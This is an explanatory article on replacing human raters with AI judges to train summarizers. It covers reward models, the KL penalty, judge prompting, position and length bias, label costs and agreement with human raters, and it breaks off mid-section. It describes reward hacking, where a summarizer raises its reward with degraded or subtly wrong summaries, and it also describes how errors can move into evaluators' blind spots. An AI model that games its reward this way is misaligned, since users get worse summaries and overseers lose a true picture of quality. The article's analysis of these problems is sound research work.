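# AI-generated preference labels in place of human raters for training summarizers

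## Preference training for summarizers and the case for replacing raters

Automatic summarization shortens a text while keeping what matters. Developers now usually build a summarizer by adapting a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Part of that adaptation is preference training, in which someone compares two summaries of the same text and records which is better. Developers collect many thousands of these records, called preference labels, and use them to train the model to write summaries more like the preferred ones.

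The preference labels used to train summarizers first came from paid human raters. Now they often come from a second language model, called a judge. Training on raters' labels is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the same procedure with a judge's labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Replacing raters with a judge is easy because the later steps of training stay the same. It is harder to determine whether the resulting summarizer deserves the same trust. A judge may detect mistakes that raters overlook, which would give people some control they did not have before. But if it misses mistakes that raters used to notice, which is also possible, the errors have only moved to where they are harder to see.

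### Why imitation was not enough

The simplest way to train a summarizer is to have it imitate example summaries. Reddit has many of these, because people who write long posts there often add a summary of a sentence or two under the heading "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). A language model trained only to imitate such examples is a supervised baseline.

A post in OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company's public account of an experiment that Nisan Stiennon and colleagues published in 2020, shows the weakness of imitation training. A 28-year-old man asks whether he is too old to take up gymnastics, and the human-written summary misspells "gymnast" as "gymnaste". Imitation training raises the probability of each word in that summary given the words before it, including the misspelling. It penalizes a model for favoring "gymnast" and for favoring 38 where the summary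 has 28, without accounting for the fact that only the second mistake would mislead a reader.

OpenAI also objected that a model that predicts what a person would write may make up facts when it is unsure. Some earlier researchers had tried replacing imitation with a formula such as ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) observe in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that such rewards did not fully match what people mean by quality. Comparisons avoid both problems. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that good example answers are expensive to collect and that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. In 2020, an OpenAI summarizer with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on human comparisons,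 beat one with 12 billion parameters that was trained only by imitation.

### Three stages, one post

Imitation did not disappear. It became the first of three stages, because a model that already writes passable summaries gives raters something worth comparing.

In the second stage, developers turn comparisons into a score. Suppose a rater sees two summaries of the gymnastics post. Summary A reads, "Athletic man, 28, wants to start gymnastics and wonders if he is too old." Summary B, one of OpenAI's examples, ends, "Is it too late for me given I live in San Jose CA?" B gives the man's city as the reason for his doubt. The post does not support this, so B fails on faithfulness, the requirement that the source support everything in the summary. A rater who notices the error picks A, and that choice becomes one preference label.

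Many such labels train a reward model, which takes a post and a summary and returns a single number, r. Developers usually make one by taking a language model, removing its final layer and putting in a layer that outputs one score. They then adjust it to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all the labeled pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

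The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so σ of the difference between two summaries' scores serves as the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first. Suppose a rater prefers summary A to summary B, and the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1.0, σ(1.0) is about 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the predicted probability would be about 0.27 and the loss about 1.31. Training therefore corrects the model most strongly on pairs where it scores the rejected summary much higher than the preferred one.

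The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding five points to every score would change nothing, and a reward of 1.2 has no meaning on its own. The formula also assumes that one number per summary is enough to predict every comparison. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and it is an approximation. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, examined 1.8 million votes comparing chatbots and found that people separate two versions of the same model more sharply than single scores predict. Training pairs for reward models often contain two samples from one model, which are even more similar. The same distortion may affect these pairs, but that is so far only a hypothesis.

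The third stage is reinforcement learning. The summarizer writes a summary of a post, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the summarizer to favor outputs that score well. OpenAI's 2020 run repeated this cycle a million times. The reward model replaces human raters at this stage, so no one checks the summaries as they are produced. But the reward model was trained on a limited number of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries, so a summarizer that produces summaries outside that range can get high scores for bad text. Raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

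To limit the wandering, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the baseline. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wrote the adjusted reward as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the post, y is the summary, π(y|x) is the probability that the summarizer in training gives to that summary, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Averaged over many summaries, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reward model scores a strange summary at 3.0. If the summarizer has become a million times likelier than the starting model to write it, the penalty is 0.1 × 13.8 = 1.38, which leaves a reward of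 1.62. An ordinary summary that scores 2.5 and has become only ten times likelier ends up with a higher reward, 2.27.

OpenAI trained summarizers with different penalty strengths and had raters evaluate the results. As the penalty weakened, the summaries improved up to a point, then got worse even though the reward model kept scoring them higher. One such summary of the gymnastics post begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and deteriorates from there. That failure is easy to spot, but the penalty offers less protection against a fluent summary with a wrong detail, since the baseline might well have written it.

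Some newer methods merge the last two stages. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for instance, trains the summarizer on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It still needs preference labels, and it learns whatever preferences they record.

### The comparisons behind the first tests

The labels in the 2020 dataset matter because researchers later used them to test whether an AI judge could replace human raters. The dataset was OpenAI's second attempt. In the first, Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human comparisons, collected through the labeling company Scale AI, to train what they called "smart copiers", summarizers that mostly lifted whole sentences from the source. Raters preferred the results even to summaries written by people. The instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The researchers suspected that some raters had checked whether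 a sentence was copied as a quick way to confirm that it was accurate, and that this had taught the model to copy.

For the next dataset, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than per summary, so they had no financial incentive to rush. Researchers onboarded the contractors, answered their questions in a shared chat room, held one-on-one video calls and tracked how often the contractors' choices agreed with the researchers' own. Each comparison showed a Reddit post with two short summaries, often from different models, and the rater recorded a choice and a confidence level. Lee and colleagues count about 92,000 comparisons in the dataset, more than the 64,832 reported in the 2020 paper.

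OpenAI collected its labels carefully by the standards of the field, but they are still an imperfect measure of which summary is better. OpenAI's researchers defined quality, and the contractors learned to apply that definition. The contractors also tended to prefer longer summaries, so the summarizers learned to write up to the maximum length allowed. OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer won 70% of comparisons against human-written summaries, but only 65% after a correction for length. An AI judge that reproduced these labels perfectly would therefore also reproduce the preference for length.

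### Where AI feedback came from

RLAIF began with chatbots. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train an assistant at the AI company Anthropic to refuse harmful requests without having people label harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles, showed a language model a conversation with two possible replies and one of the principles, and asked which reply fit the principle better. This produced 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness. They trained one reward model on these and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

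Crowdworkers who then tried the finished assistants found the new ones less harmful than those trained on human labels alone. Readers can't judge the quality of the AI labels from this result, because other things had changed too. The new assistants began reinforcement learning after a round of training on their own revised answers, while the older ones started from a plain pretrained model. The human harmlessness labels also came from a time when raters tended to reward evasive replies, and the researchers had since told crowdworkers to prefer non-evasive ones. Lee and colleagues at Google compared the two sources of labels directly, training one reward model on the raters' choices from OpenAI's summarization data and another on an AI judge's choices for the same dataset.

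Bai and colleagues observe that in RLHF the reward already comes from a model trained on human judgments, which makes replacing the raters look like a smaller change than it sounds. People move one step further from the reward, to writing the instructions that the AI judge applies. They also warn that this means automating more of the decision-making and "quite possibly obscuring" it.

### Two reasons to replace raters

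Human labels are slow and expensive to collect. Lee and colleagues estimate that labels from an AI judge cost less than a tenth as much. If a developer later decides that summaries should be shorter, or should always mention dosages, human raters have to start again because their old comparisons reflect the old standard. With an AI judge, the developer rewrites the instructions and runs the labeling again.

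The other reason is that some summaries are hard for people to judge. Anyone can check a summary of the gymnastics post in a minute by reading the post. A rater who has not read a novel can tell whether a summary of it is fluent, but not whether it leaves out the death of a main character, which would be a failure of coverage, the inclusion of what matters in the source. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) chose whole novels as a test for this reason in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, and used models trained on smaller parts of the task to help people judge the larger one. In later work on models that write critiques, OpenAI warned that if unaided raters judge hard tasks, models may learn to produce answers that look good but contain errors that people systematically fail to notice. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which Anthropic's *Measuring Progress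 on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

These two reasons call for different evidence. If the aim is to save money, the judge only has to do as well as competent raters, and a developer can test this by having both label the same sample. If the aim is to check what raters cannot, matching their labels proves little, because those labels are in doubt. A good record on Reddit posts supports using a judge to save money, but it does not show that the judge can check what raters cannot.

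### Which errors get caught

An error in a summary falls into one of four cases, depending on whether raters would catch it and whether the judge would.

| | Judge catches the error | Judge misses the error |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters catch the error** | Either source of labels teaches the summarizer to avoid it | Blind spot moved: the swap removes a check that worked |
| **Raters miss the error** | Oversight extended: the swap adds a check that people lacked | Error stays hidden under either source of labels |

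A blind spot is a kind of error that an evaluator regularly misses. If human raters skim past the San Jose mistake but an AI judge compares each clause with the post and marks the summary down, using the judge has increased oversight. If the raters would have caught the mistake but the judge overlooks it because the wording is smooth, the blind spot has moved. Working conditions also affect which errors an evaluator misses. A contractor who is paid by the hour and has a short post to check catches errors that the same contractor would miss with a 300-page report and ten minutes.

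Overall success rates do not show whether human raters and an AI judge mostly catch the same flaws or different ones. If each catches 70 of 100 flawed summaries, they might catch the same 70, in which case replacing the raters with the judge changes nothing and 30 still go undetected. But they might have only 45 in common. The judge would then catch 25 that the raters missed and miss 25 that they caught, and both would miss only 5. In that case, a developer would do far better to keep both than to choose between them.

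Agreement, the share of pairs on which the judge and the raters choose the same summary, has a similar limit. A disagreement lowers it equally whether the judge or the raters are right. When they agree, both may have made the same mistake. Telling these cases apart requires a third source of truth, such as a slow expert reading or a deliberately planted error.

Reinforcement learning favors whatever earns reward, so a summarizer will tend to make an error more often if the error makes summaries more appealing and the labels never penalize it. Evaluating the summarizer again with the same evaluator will not reveal this. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to have the same raters both train and grade a model, because a good grade shows that the model has learned to satisfy those raters, but not whether their judgments captured what mattered. The same problem arises when a judge supplies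 the training labels and then scores the finished summarizer.

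## Getting a preference label from a model

A developer who wants preference labels from a judge model has to decide how to word the question and how to interpret the answer. Lee and colleagues worked out how to do both in 2023 with PaLM 2, a family of language models from Google. Unless stated otherwise, their judge was the largest PaLM 2 model, which Google had tuned to follow general instructions but not to grade summaries.

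The researchers tested different prompts on 3,000 to 4,000 of OpenAI's Reddit comparisons, keeping only pairs on which the human rater had been confident. For each prompt, they measured how often the model agreed with the raters. How useful that measure is depends partly on how often raters agree with each other. In a sample of that size, a result near 77% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so differences of a few tenths of a point are noise. PaLM 2 and its scores are long out of date, but developers still use the procedure, and some choices that looked sensible made the labels worse.

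### What goes into the prompt

The prompt opens with a preamble. The plain version tells the judge that it is an expert rater and should "output 1 or 2 to indicate which summary is better". The detailed version resembles the guidelines a company would give to paid raters, and defines four criteria:

- Coherence: the summary is easy to understand on its own.
- Accuracy: it "doesn't say things that aren't in the article", doesn't mix people up and doesn't mislead. This is faithfulness under another name.
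- Coverage: someone who reads only the summary would not miss important information about the situation.
- Overall quality: the summary represents the post well, all things considered.

The prompt continues after the preamble with the post, the two summaries, and the ending "Preferred Summary=". A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and this ending makes "1" or "2" the natural next token.

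| Version of the prompt | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|
| Plain | 76.1% |
| Plain, with a written rationale | 77.5% |
| Detailed | 77.4% |
| Detailed, with a written rationale | 78.0% |
| Detailed, with two worked examples | 76.3% |
| Detailed, with eight worked examples | 69.8% |
| Detailed, with 16 rationales sampled at high temperature | 72.8% |

Defining the criteria raised agreement by 1.3 points. Defining them made little difference when the same judge compared chatbot replies for helpfulness, perhaps because a good summary is harder to define than a helpful answer.

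Worked examples usually help language models, but they lowered the judge's agreement in this task. Lee and colleagues picked examples by hand to cover a range of topics, and agreement fell from 77.4% with no examples to 69.8% with eight. To check whether they had chosen poor examples, they ran the plain prompt ten times with a different random example each time. The best run reached 76.1%, the same as the plain prompt with no example. They guess that the judge could already do the task and that the examples interfered. A developer who adds examples should measure agreement before and after.

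### A rationale before the verdict

With the best-performing prompt, the researchers ran the judge twice. In the first pass, the prompt ended by asking the judge to consider the criteria and explain which summary was better, and the judge wrote a rationale averaging 61 tokens. In the second pass, the researchers added that rationale and the usual ending to the original prompt and took the judge's verdict. This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Adding a rationale gained 1.4 points with the plain prompt but only 0.6 points with the detailed one, and the smaller gain is within the noise.

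A judge's rationale is not a dependable record of what went wrong with a summary. In one published example, a man worries because his girlfriend has yet to begin college. The first summary garbles this into insecurity "due to lack of college graduation". The judge preferred the second summary, which is clearly better, but its rationale included the false claim that the first had described the girlfriend as a graduate. An audit of the preferences alone would have missed this misreading, which appears only in the rationale.

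Using one rationale helped a little, but sampling 16 per pair and averaging the verdicts lowered agreement. To get different rationales, the researchers had to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model departs from its most likely next token. Agreement was 78.0% with a single rationale at a temperature of zero. With averaging, it was 76.2% at 0.3 and 72.8% at 1.0. Sampling four rationales gave nearly the same results as sampling 16. Agreement probably fell because random sampling produced worse rationales. In one case about sick kittens, the high-temperature rationale listed a diagnosis as a strength of the second summary, though only the first summary mentioned it.

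### From two tokens to a soft label

Lee and colleagues recorded the judge's verdict using the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens "1" and "2", rather than simply noting which one it writes. Suppose it gives "1" a probability of 0.60 and "2" a probability of 0.15, with the remaining 0.25 spread over other tokens. Rescaling the first two to sum to 1 gives 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80 for the first summary and 0.20 for the second. This pair of numbers is a soft label, whereas a hard label would be 1 and 0.

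Soft labels change what the reward model learns. If p is the label for summary A and Δ is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the loss becomes

loss = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

With p = 1, this is the formula for human labels, and training always pushes the two scores further apart. With p = 0.60, the loss is smallest when σ(Δ) = 0.60, where the gap Δ between the scores is about 0.41. A reward model that scored A at 1.2 and B at 0.2 would predict a 73% preference for A. Training on a hard label for A would widen that gap, while training on the soft label would narrow it toward 0.41. Doubtful comparisons therefore influence the rewards less, if the judge's probabilities reflect real doubt.

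### Showing each pair in both orders

Judge models tend to favor a summary because of its position in the prompt, an effect called position bias. The researchers corrected for it by running every pair a second time with the summaries swapped, then averaging the two results.

Suppose the judge gives summary A a probability of 0.80 when A comes first and 0.40 when A comes second. The label for A is the average, (0.80 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.60. B got 0.60 when it came first, so the first summary won both runs. Recording only the winners would give each summary one vote and no information about which is better. Averaging the probabilities still yields a mild preference for A, because A got 0.80 when it came first and B got only 0.60.

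Averaging only roughly cancels the effect of position. *DIAL* (2026), a method for combining judges with a small number of human comparisons, points to an older alternative that includes display order as a term in the Bradley–Terry model. Position then adds a fixed amount b to the log-odds of whichever summary comes first. The log-odds of 0.80 are 1.39 and those of 0.40 are −0.41. Half their sum, 0.49, is the preference for A with the position effect removed, and half their difference, 0.90, is b. A preference of 0.49 corresponds to a probability of 0.62, close to the simple average. The value of b is more useful, because it shows that position affected this verdict more than the summaries did.

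When a label of 0.60 for summary A is an average over both presentation orders, it doesn't show whether the judge's preference changed with the order. A judge that gave A 0.60 in both orders would produce the same label as one whose scores differed but averaged 0.60. Anyone building a dataset should store both raw scores, since they can't be recovered from the average.

### Smaller judges

Lee and colleagues repeated the labeling with two smaller PaLM 2 models, using the detailed prompt with a rationale.

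| Judge | Agreement with raters | Same position chosen after a swap | Position usually favored in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% | First (94%) |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% | Second (91%) |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 56% | Second (99%) |

When each pair is shown in both orders, a judge choosing at random would pick the same position both times in half of all pairs. The smallest model did so slightly more often, and in those cases it nearly always picked the summary shown second. Its labels, averaged over the two orders, still matched the raters' more often than chance, so they carried some information despite the position bias.

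The large model favored the opposite position from the two smaller ones, so a standard correction, such as discounting the first position by a set amount, would not work for all three. Later work on general questions also found large differences between models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested models on 1,120 pairs of answers and swapped the order within each pair. The verdict failed to reverse properly after the swap 25% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for the small open model Qwen3-4B and 76% for the older Llama 3 8B.

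### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues priced their labels at what OpenAI charged for GPT-4 in 2023, although PaLM 2 had done the labeling: $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. With a prompt of 830 tokens, a rationale of 61 and two orders, the cost per pair was

2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057, or about $0.06

Google Cloud's annotation service charged about $0.11 per 50 words for human labels. A post and two summaries averaged 304 words, so a human label cost 304 / 50 × $0.11 = $0.67, nearly twelve times as much as a label from a model.

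The paper acknowledges that its cost estimate excludes training raters, the higher pay of experts and the work of setting up the judge. The estimate also omits the second pass of the labeling procedure, which processes the prompt again along with the judge's rationale. This adds 891 input tokens for each order in which the two summaries are shown. Unless the provider discounts repeated input, including these tokens raises the cost to about $0.11 a pair and cuts the cost advantage over human labels from twelvefold to sixfold.

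Since prices change often, a formula is more useful than a figure. If a provider charges P dollars per million input tokens and Q dollars per million output tokens, the full procedure costs

2 × (1,721 × P + 61 × Q) / 1,000,000 dollars per pair

At P = 1 and Q = 5, for instance, a pair costs $0.004, and labeling all 92,000 pairs in OpenAI's dataset costs less than $400. Human labels for the same dataset would cost about $62,000 at the 2023 rate. A judge that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict needs no second pass, but it costs about $0.02 a pair at those prices, almost all of it for the reasoning.

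At these prices, checking the judge is the main expense. Having people label 2,000 pairs for comparison would cost $1,340 at the 2023 rate, more than three times the cost of the judge's labels for the entire dataset. A developer under pressure to save money will be tempted to cut the human sample, but would then have no way to tell whether the judge's labels were worth paying for.

### Reasoning judges and written rubrics

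Many recent judges are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They don't need a separate request for a rationale, but their reasoning can make the soft label less useful.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had the open model Qwen3-235B score chatbot answers from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as truthfulness. For each score, they used the average of the five digits, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, instead of the digit it wrote. With reasoning switched off, the judge gave the preferred answer a higher score in 76.7% of about 61,000 pairs. With reasoning on, the figure fell to 73.5% and labeling ran about 15 times slower. The reasoning had usually determined the score before the judge wrote it. In 88% of pairs, the judge put all its probability on a single digit for every quality of both answers, so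 the weighted average was the same as the digit it wrote.

Melikidze and colleagues concluded that reasoning made the judge worse, but their figures leave room for doubt because they counted ties as failures. With reasoning, the judge picked the wrong answer less often, but 11.3% of its verdicts were ties, compared with none without reasoning. If each tie counted as half a success, the reasoning judge would be ahead, at 79.2%.

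Other evidence on the same model favors reasoning. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared AI judges with physicians on medical answers, using a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. Qwen3-235B scored 0.055 lower with reasoning off, while for the smaller Qwen3-32B the difference was only 0.01. Temperature also had little effect on the smaller model's agreement, which stayed between 0.668 and 0.671 at every setting from 0 to 1. If that holds for summaries, a developer could run a reasoning judge several times and use the share of votes as a soft label, though a similar method failed with PaLM 2.

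The judges in that experiment did not weigh whole answers. They applied rubrics, lists of specific criteria that each earn or lose points. The judge decides separately whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points, limited to the range 0 to 1

A rubric for the gymnastics post might give 2 points for stating the man's age and 4 for including his question about whether he is too old, and subtract 3 for a reason the post does not support. A summary that includes both and gives no unsupported reason scores 6/6, or 1.0. One that also gives San Jose as a reason scores 3/6, or 0.5. The deduction makes the judge check for the San Jose error instead of relying on an overall impression.

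Checking answers against a rubric takes time. Ye and colleagues had four answers to grade per question on about 11 criteria, or some 44 verdicts, and in their early runs grading took 70–80% of the time in each training step. Someone also has to write the rubric. Physicians helped Ye and colleagues write theirs, but a rubric specific to one summary has to be written by someone who has read the source, which is the work that developers hoped to avoid. A rubric general enough to fit every document would be much like the four criteria of 2023.

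A weak judge model can grade leniently even when it uses a rubric. When three models graded the same model's answers with the same rubrics, GPT-4.1, which agreed best with physicians, gave an average score of 0.147, while Kimi K2 gave 0.250 and Qwen3-32B gave 0.288. Qwen3-32B had written the answers, so a preference for its own writing may explain part of its higher average, but Kimi K2 had not written them and also scored them higher than GPT-4.1 did.

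### Choosing which pairs to label

A developer can also reduce the number of labels needed by choosing pairs more carefully. *ActiveUltraFeedback* does this in a loop over batches of 64 prompts. Thirty open models answer each prompt. A group of small reward models then scores every answer, and the spread of their scores indicates how uncertain the estimate of its quality is. The program uses these estimates to pick two answers per prompt, has the judge label each pair, and retrains the reward models before the next batch.

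Comparing the two answers most likely to be the best did worse than picking pairs at random, because both answers were so good (4.86 and 4.58 out of 5 on average, for one such method) that there was little to learn from the difference. The best selection rules that Melikidze and colleagues introduced instead choose pairs with a large gap in score. DeltaUCB picks the two answers whose scores could plausibly lie furthest apart. For example, answers scored 1.0 ± 0.5 and −0.5 ± 1.0 could differ by as much as 3.0. DRTS draws random scores from within each answer's range of uncertainty and pairs a high draw with a low one.

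Chatbots trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules beat chatbots trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models gained less and needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full original dataset. The rules reduce only the number of labels needed, since thirty models still have to answer every prompt. They are therefore worthwhile when labels come from experts or slow reasoning judges, but not when a label costs less than half a cent.

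This experiment did not involve summarization, and the preference for wide score gaps could be a problem for summaries. Two fluent summaries that differ in one wrong detail will usually get similar scores, so a rule that selects pairs with wide gaps would tend to skip them. The summarizer would then get little training on the kind of error that is hardest to notice. A developer could set aside part of the labeling budget for close pairs, though judges are also least reliable on those pairs.

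### Order effects in recent judges

Recent judge models still show position bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four open models summarize 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, then had four judges released in 2024 and 2025 compare pairs of summaries in both orders. Because the longer summary had been winning 74% of decided comparisons, they first kept every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, which lowered that figure to 57%. When required to name a winner, the judges still chose the same position in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs.

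These rates are higher than the 18% for PaLM 2 Large, but that doesn't mean the newer judges are worse. The Reddit test kept only pairs on which a person had a clear preference, while the *Guardian* summaries were near-paraphrases of each other. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, also reports that position bias is strongest when candidates are close in quality.

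The favored position depended on where the article appeared in the prompt. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came before both and the second when it came after. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second for 1%. With the article last, it chose the second summary in both orders for 26% and the first for 7%. The prompt for PaLM 2 put the post first, so the large model's preference for the first summary fits this pattern, but the two smaller models' preferences do not.

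Newer models differ widely in position bias. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three judges on SummEval, a standard collection of machine-written news summaries. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no position bias, while Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders for 794 samples and the first in both orders for only one. GPT-4o-mini also favored the second summary, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small test on 29 general questions, it chose the answer shown first in most of its verdicts on 21 of them. A developer therefore has to measure a model's position bias with the prompt and kind of summary they will use, rather than look it up.

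More capable judges do not reliably avoid order effects. *Tampered ML* (2026) had judges choose between an original design for a machine-learning study and a version with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the most visible order effects of the models tested. When it chose correctly in only one order, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw 92% of the time, so it could usually find the error but still picked the flawed version after a swap. If the same happens with summaries, a judge run in one order will miss some errors it could have caught, and running both orders is a simple way to find these cases.

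Some developers now train judges with a reward for giving the same verdict whichever summary comes first. Zarei and colleagues tried changing the questions instead. Their judges assessed each criterion separately, wrote an analysis first and could answer "Equal". Adding the analysis and the "Equal" option to criterion-by-criterion judging cut order disagreements by 44% to 65%. Offering "Equal" without the analysis often increased disagreements, because judges would call a tie in one order and name a winner in the other. The full method also left few usable labels, because the same summary won in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons. In most of the rest, the judge called a tie both times. Disagreement was highest on informativeness, the criterion closest to coverage. No people labeled these summaries, so it is unknown whether the ties were real or the judges missed differences that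 readers would care about.

Scoring each summary on its own avoids the problem, since there is no order to swap. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten judges, most of them from 2024, on 1,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using the same four criteria that PaLM 2 had used. All ten agreed with raters more often when they scored each summary from 1 to 10 than when they compared the two. Llama 3.1 405B agreed with raters 79% of the time when scoring and 73% when comparing, and Llama 3 70B agreed 74% and 58% of the time.

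The test was somewhat unfair to comparisons because He and colleagues measured agreement in each order and averaged the two percentages. The 2023 procedure averages the probabilities before picking a winner, which can recover a preference that position bias would otherwise hide. Scoring summaries separately also produces ties when both get the same whole number, and He and colleagues do not explain how their agreement figures count ties. A developer choosing between the two methods should run both on the same human-labeled sample, apply the order correction, and report ties separately.

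## Checking a model's labels against human judgment

Agreement between a model's labels and a sample of human labels is easy to compute but harder to interpret. With its best prompt, PaLM 2 chose the same summary as OpenAI's raters 78% of the time. Lee and colleagues considered this good in absolute terms because, by their account, people had agreed with each other on the same dataset only 73–77% of the time. This comparison is limited evidence that the model can replace human raters with little loss, because the two figures come from different people and different pairs of summaries. Even a fair comparison would leave open whether the people were right.

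### Where the human figure came from

The range comes from OpenAI's original experiment, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which reported several agreement rates. Neither end of the range measures how often hired raters agreed with one another.

| Who | Which comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor and researcher | Two summaries from the same supervised baseline | 77% |
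| Two researchers | Two summaries from the same supervised baseline | 73% |
| Two contractors | The training data | 72% |
| Two researchers | The hardest pairs, both from one summarizer after reinforcement learning | about 65% |
| Two researchers | The easiest pairs, a baseline's summary against a human-written one | about 80% |
| Two researchers | Pairs they had discussed with each other | about 95% |

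The 77% partly measures how well OpenAI's training worked, since the company taught its contractors to choose as its researchers would and fired the weakest performers. It doesn't show that contractors were more consistent than researchers, because the margins of error were 2 and 4 points and the gap could be chance. The difficulty of the comparison mattered more, with researchers agreeing about 15 points more often on the easiest pairs than on the hardest. After discussion they agreed almost every time, which suggests that many disagreements were oversights rather than differences of taste, though discussion can also persuade people to change their preferences.

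Lee and colleagues tested their judge on relatively easy pairs of summaries. OpenAI's raters had marked each choice on a nine-point scale, with confident preferences at either end, and Lee and colleagues kept only the pairs marked 1, 2, 8 or 9. Stiennon and colleagues had also looked for confident choices. They set a confidence cutoff for each contractor, above which they expected the contractor to agree with the researchers 80% of the time. If the two methods selected similar pairs, the judge's 78% should be compared with a human figure of about 80%. The judge then labeled the whole dataset for training, including the less certain pairs excluded from the agreement test.

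### Working out the ceiling

Raters make mistakes, so even a perfect judge would sometimes disagree with them. To estimate how often, suppose that every pair has a better summary, that each rater picks it with probability q, and that the raters' errors are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement, a, is

a = q² + (1 − q)², which gives q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

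If raters agree 75% of the time, q is about 0.85. A perfect judge would agree with a single rater only 85% of the time, because the rater is wrong on the rest. A judge that is right with probability j agrees with a rater at the rate

jq + (1 − j)(1 − q)

Setting this to 0.78 gives a j of about 0.90. On these assumptions, the judge is right more often than the raters who tested it. The result depends heavily on how often raters agree on the pairs in the test:

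| Raters agree with each other | Each rater is right, and a perfect judge would score | A judge that scores 78% is right |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85% | 90% |
| 80% | 89% | 86% |
| 85% | 92% | 83% |

PaLM 2 looks better than a contractor if the human agreement rate is 75%, but slightly worse if it is 80%, which is probably closer for confident pairs.

OpenAI's data allow a rough test of the independence assumption. Contractors agreed with each other 72% of the time, which implies that each was right about 83% of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority choice of three contractors would be right about 92% of the time, and agreement with researchers would rise from 72% to about 78%. When Stiennon and colleagues used majority choices on the comparisons that had enough labels, agreement rose to 77%, so the contractors' errors seem to have been mostly independent.

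The same result supports the assumption that most pairs have a better summary. If half the pairs had an obvious winner and raters chose at random on the rest, raters would still agree 75% of the time. But a majority of three would agree with another rater no more often than a single rater would, and no judge would agree with a rater more than 75% of the time on average. The five-point gain suggests that OpenAI's pairs mostly did not follow this pattern.

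### A bias that everyone shares

Contractors who label independently can still share a preference with the researchers and the judge. Suppose the raters are right 85% of the time and the judge 90%, except in a fifth of the pairs, where the worse summary has a feature they all favor, such as a smoother style or greater length. On those pairs, the raters pick the worse summary 85% of the time and the judge picks it 90%.

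Raters still agree with each other 75% of the time and with the judge 78% of the time, because two evaluators drawn to the same wrong summary agree as often as two drawn to the right one. But a rater is now right in only 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 71% of pairs, and the judge in 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 74%. The calculation above would still give the judge an accuracy of 90%.

On the affected pairs, the judge picks the wrong summary more often than the raters would, because it follows the common preference more consistently. Adding raters also makes errors more common, since a majority of three would pick the wrong summary about 94% of the time. The example is realistic because OpenAI's contractors favored longer summaries, and recent AI judges have tended to as well.

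### One judge, two groups of people

Groups of raters can also disagree with each other. SummEval contains 1,600 summaries, written by 16 summarizers for the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. SummEval reports that the experts' scores were almost unrelated to the crowdworkers'. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) examines what this means for testing a judge, using the open model Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters.

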